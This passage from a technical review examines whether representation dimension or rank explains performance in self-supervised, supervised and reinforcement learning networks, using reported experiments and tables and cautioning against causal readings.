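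In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the readouts improved and then abruptly got worse, and none returned to its peak. The training loss kept falling and RankMe kept rising overall. Kakati tracked eleven label-free signals, and eight of them, including RankMe and an intrinsic dimension estimate, gave better scores to the runs that declined than to comparable runs that did not. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest RankMe left the readouts' average $R^2$ a median of 0.21 below its peak, the same shortfall as taking the last checkpoint.

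Nearly every decline affected the same combination of the three factors, and other combinations stayed readable. An encoder can therefore spread its variance more evenly while one useful direction becomes harder to read. RankMe on the projector's output stayed near its maximum throughout, so the projector had not collapsed.

The decline did not occur when Kakati made the shapes in the two views only partly correlated. Because this changed what the encoder had to learn, the result suggests that the training task mattered more than the rank. The evidence comes from small encoders and one image generator, and only three of ten runs declined when Kakati gave the Gaussian term its recommended weight.

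### Reducing collapse in a supervised network

In supervised learning, Harun and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both high and low dimension from one network. To improve transfer, they used a penalty that limits neural collapse in the encoder. To help the network detect images from unfamiliar classes, they added a frozen projector that produces collapse. The detection error in the next table is the share of unfamiliar images that the network accepts as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

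| Network | Detection error, ordinary | Detection error, new | Error on the trained task, ordinary | Error on the trained task, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-17 | 94.9% | 65.1% | 12.2% | 12.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 97.4% | 69.7% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| ViT-Tiny | 90.2% | 83.2% | 31.8% | 32.0% |

A detector that guessed at random would have an error of 95%, and the ordinary VGG and ResNet did no better, so the improvement is measured from a very weak baseline. The new VGG's projector is better than its encoder at detection, with an error of 65% against 88%, but worse at transfer, with an error of 66% against 42%.

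Harun and colleagues also changed the components of the VGG one at a time. Adding the penalty raised the encoder's ratio of within-class to between-class variance from 1.3 to 2.2 and lowered the transfer error by 2.7 points. Replacing batch normalisation raised the ratio about as much, from 1.4 to 2.2, but lowered the error by 10.1 points, so most of its benefit must come from something other than reduced collapse.

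The most direct test of dimension varied the strength of the penalty in a VGG-17 that had no projector and learned only ten classes.

| Strength of the penalty | Effective rank | Transfer error | Error on the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,212 | 77.8% | 9.2% |
| 0.1 | 2,964 | 68.9% | 9.8% |
| 0.2 | 3,171 | 67.9% | 10.2% |
| 0.6 | 3,761 | 65.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.0 | 4,815 | 65.0% | 12.8% |

Rank rose and transfer improved with each increase in the penalty's strength, while accuracy on the trained task fell. Most of the gain in transfer came from the weakest penalty. Between strengths of 0.6 and 1.0, the rank rose by 28% but the transfer error hardly changed. The penalty pushes each vector away from its nearest neighbour, so it also increases the variation within each class and changes which features the network learns. The experiment shows that the penalty improves transfer, but doesn't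 show that the higher rank is the reason.

### Feature rank in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards, such as the score in a video game. Many of these programs use a network to estimate the future reward of each action, and train it on targets that come partly from its own earlier estimates. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2021) measured the feature rank of such networks, the number of singular values of the last hidden layer's activations needed to reach 99% of their sum. The rank fell during training, often together with performance, and they argued that the loss of rank causes poor performance. Penalising the gap between the largest and smallest singular values often helped, but the penalty also limits the size of the activations, which can itself affect training.

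Gulcehre and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied programs that learn from fixed recordings of past behaviour. They found a clear association between rank and performance only in restricted settings, and it disappeared when they varied the architecture and training settings more widely. The learning rate, for example, can affect both rank and performance without either causing the other.

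Later work treats the fall in rank as part of a broader problem called loss of plasticity, in which a network that trains for a long time on changing data becomes slower to learn anything new. Lyle and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, linked loss of plasticity to changes in the curvature of the training loss. Dohare and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, found that rank fell while weights grew and more units stopped responding to any input. They preserved the network's ability to learn by resetting a small share of little-used units throughout training, but this affects all three symptoms, so the result does not show that the fall in rank caused the loss of plasticity.

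### Changing the dimension and nothing else

None of these training methods isolates dimension, but researchers could test the effect of linear dimension alone by freezing a representation and rescaling its principal components to equal variance. This raises the participation ratio to its maximum and is reversible, so it discards no information. A least-squares readout fitted to more examples than there are directions would make exactly the same predictions before and after the rescaling.

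With few examples, theory predicts that the effect depends on the task. In the earlier example with ten strong directions and 990 weak ones, the error with 100 examples was 1.2 for a target along the strong directions and 5.2 for one along ten of the weak ones. Rescaling raises the participation ratio from 39 to 1,000 and changes both errors to 4.7, which is much worse for the first target and slightly better for the second.

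An experiment cannot lower the true intrinsic dimension of a point cloud without discarding information. A smooth, reversible map leaves this dimension unchanged, so a layer can lower it only by mapping some distinct inputs to the same point. The effect on performance depends on whether the task needed the discarded information.
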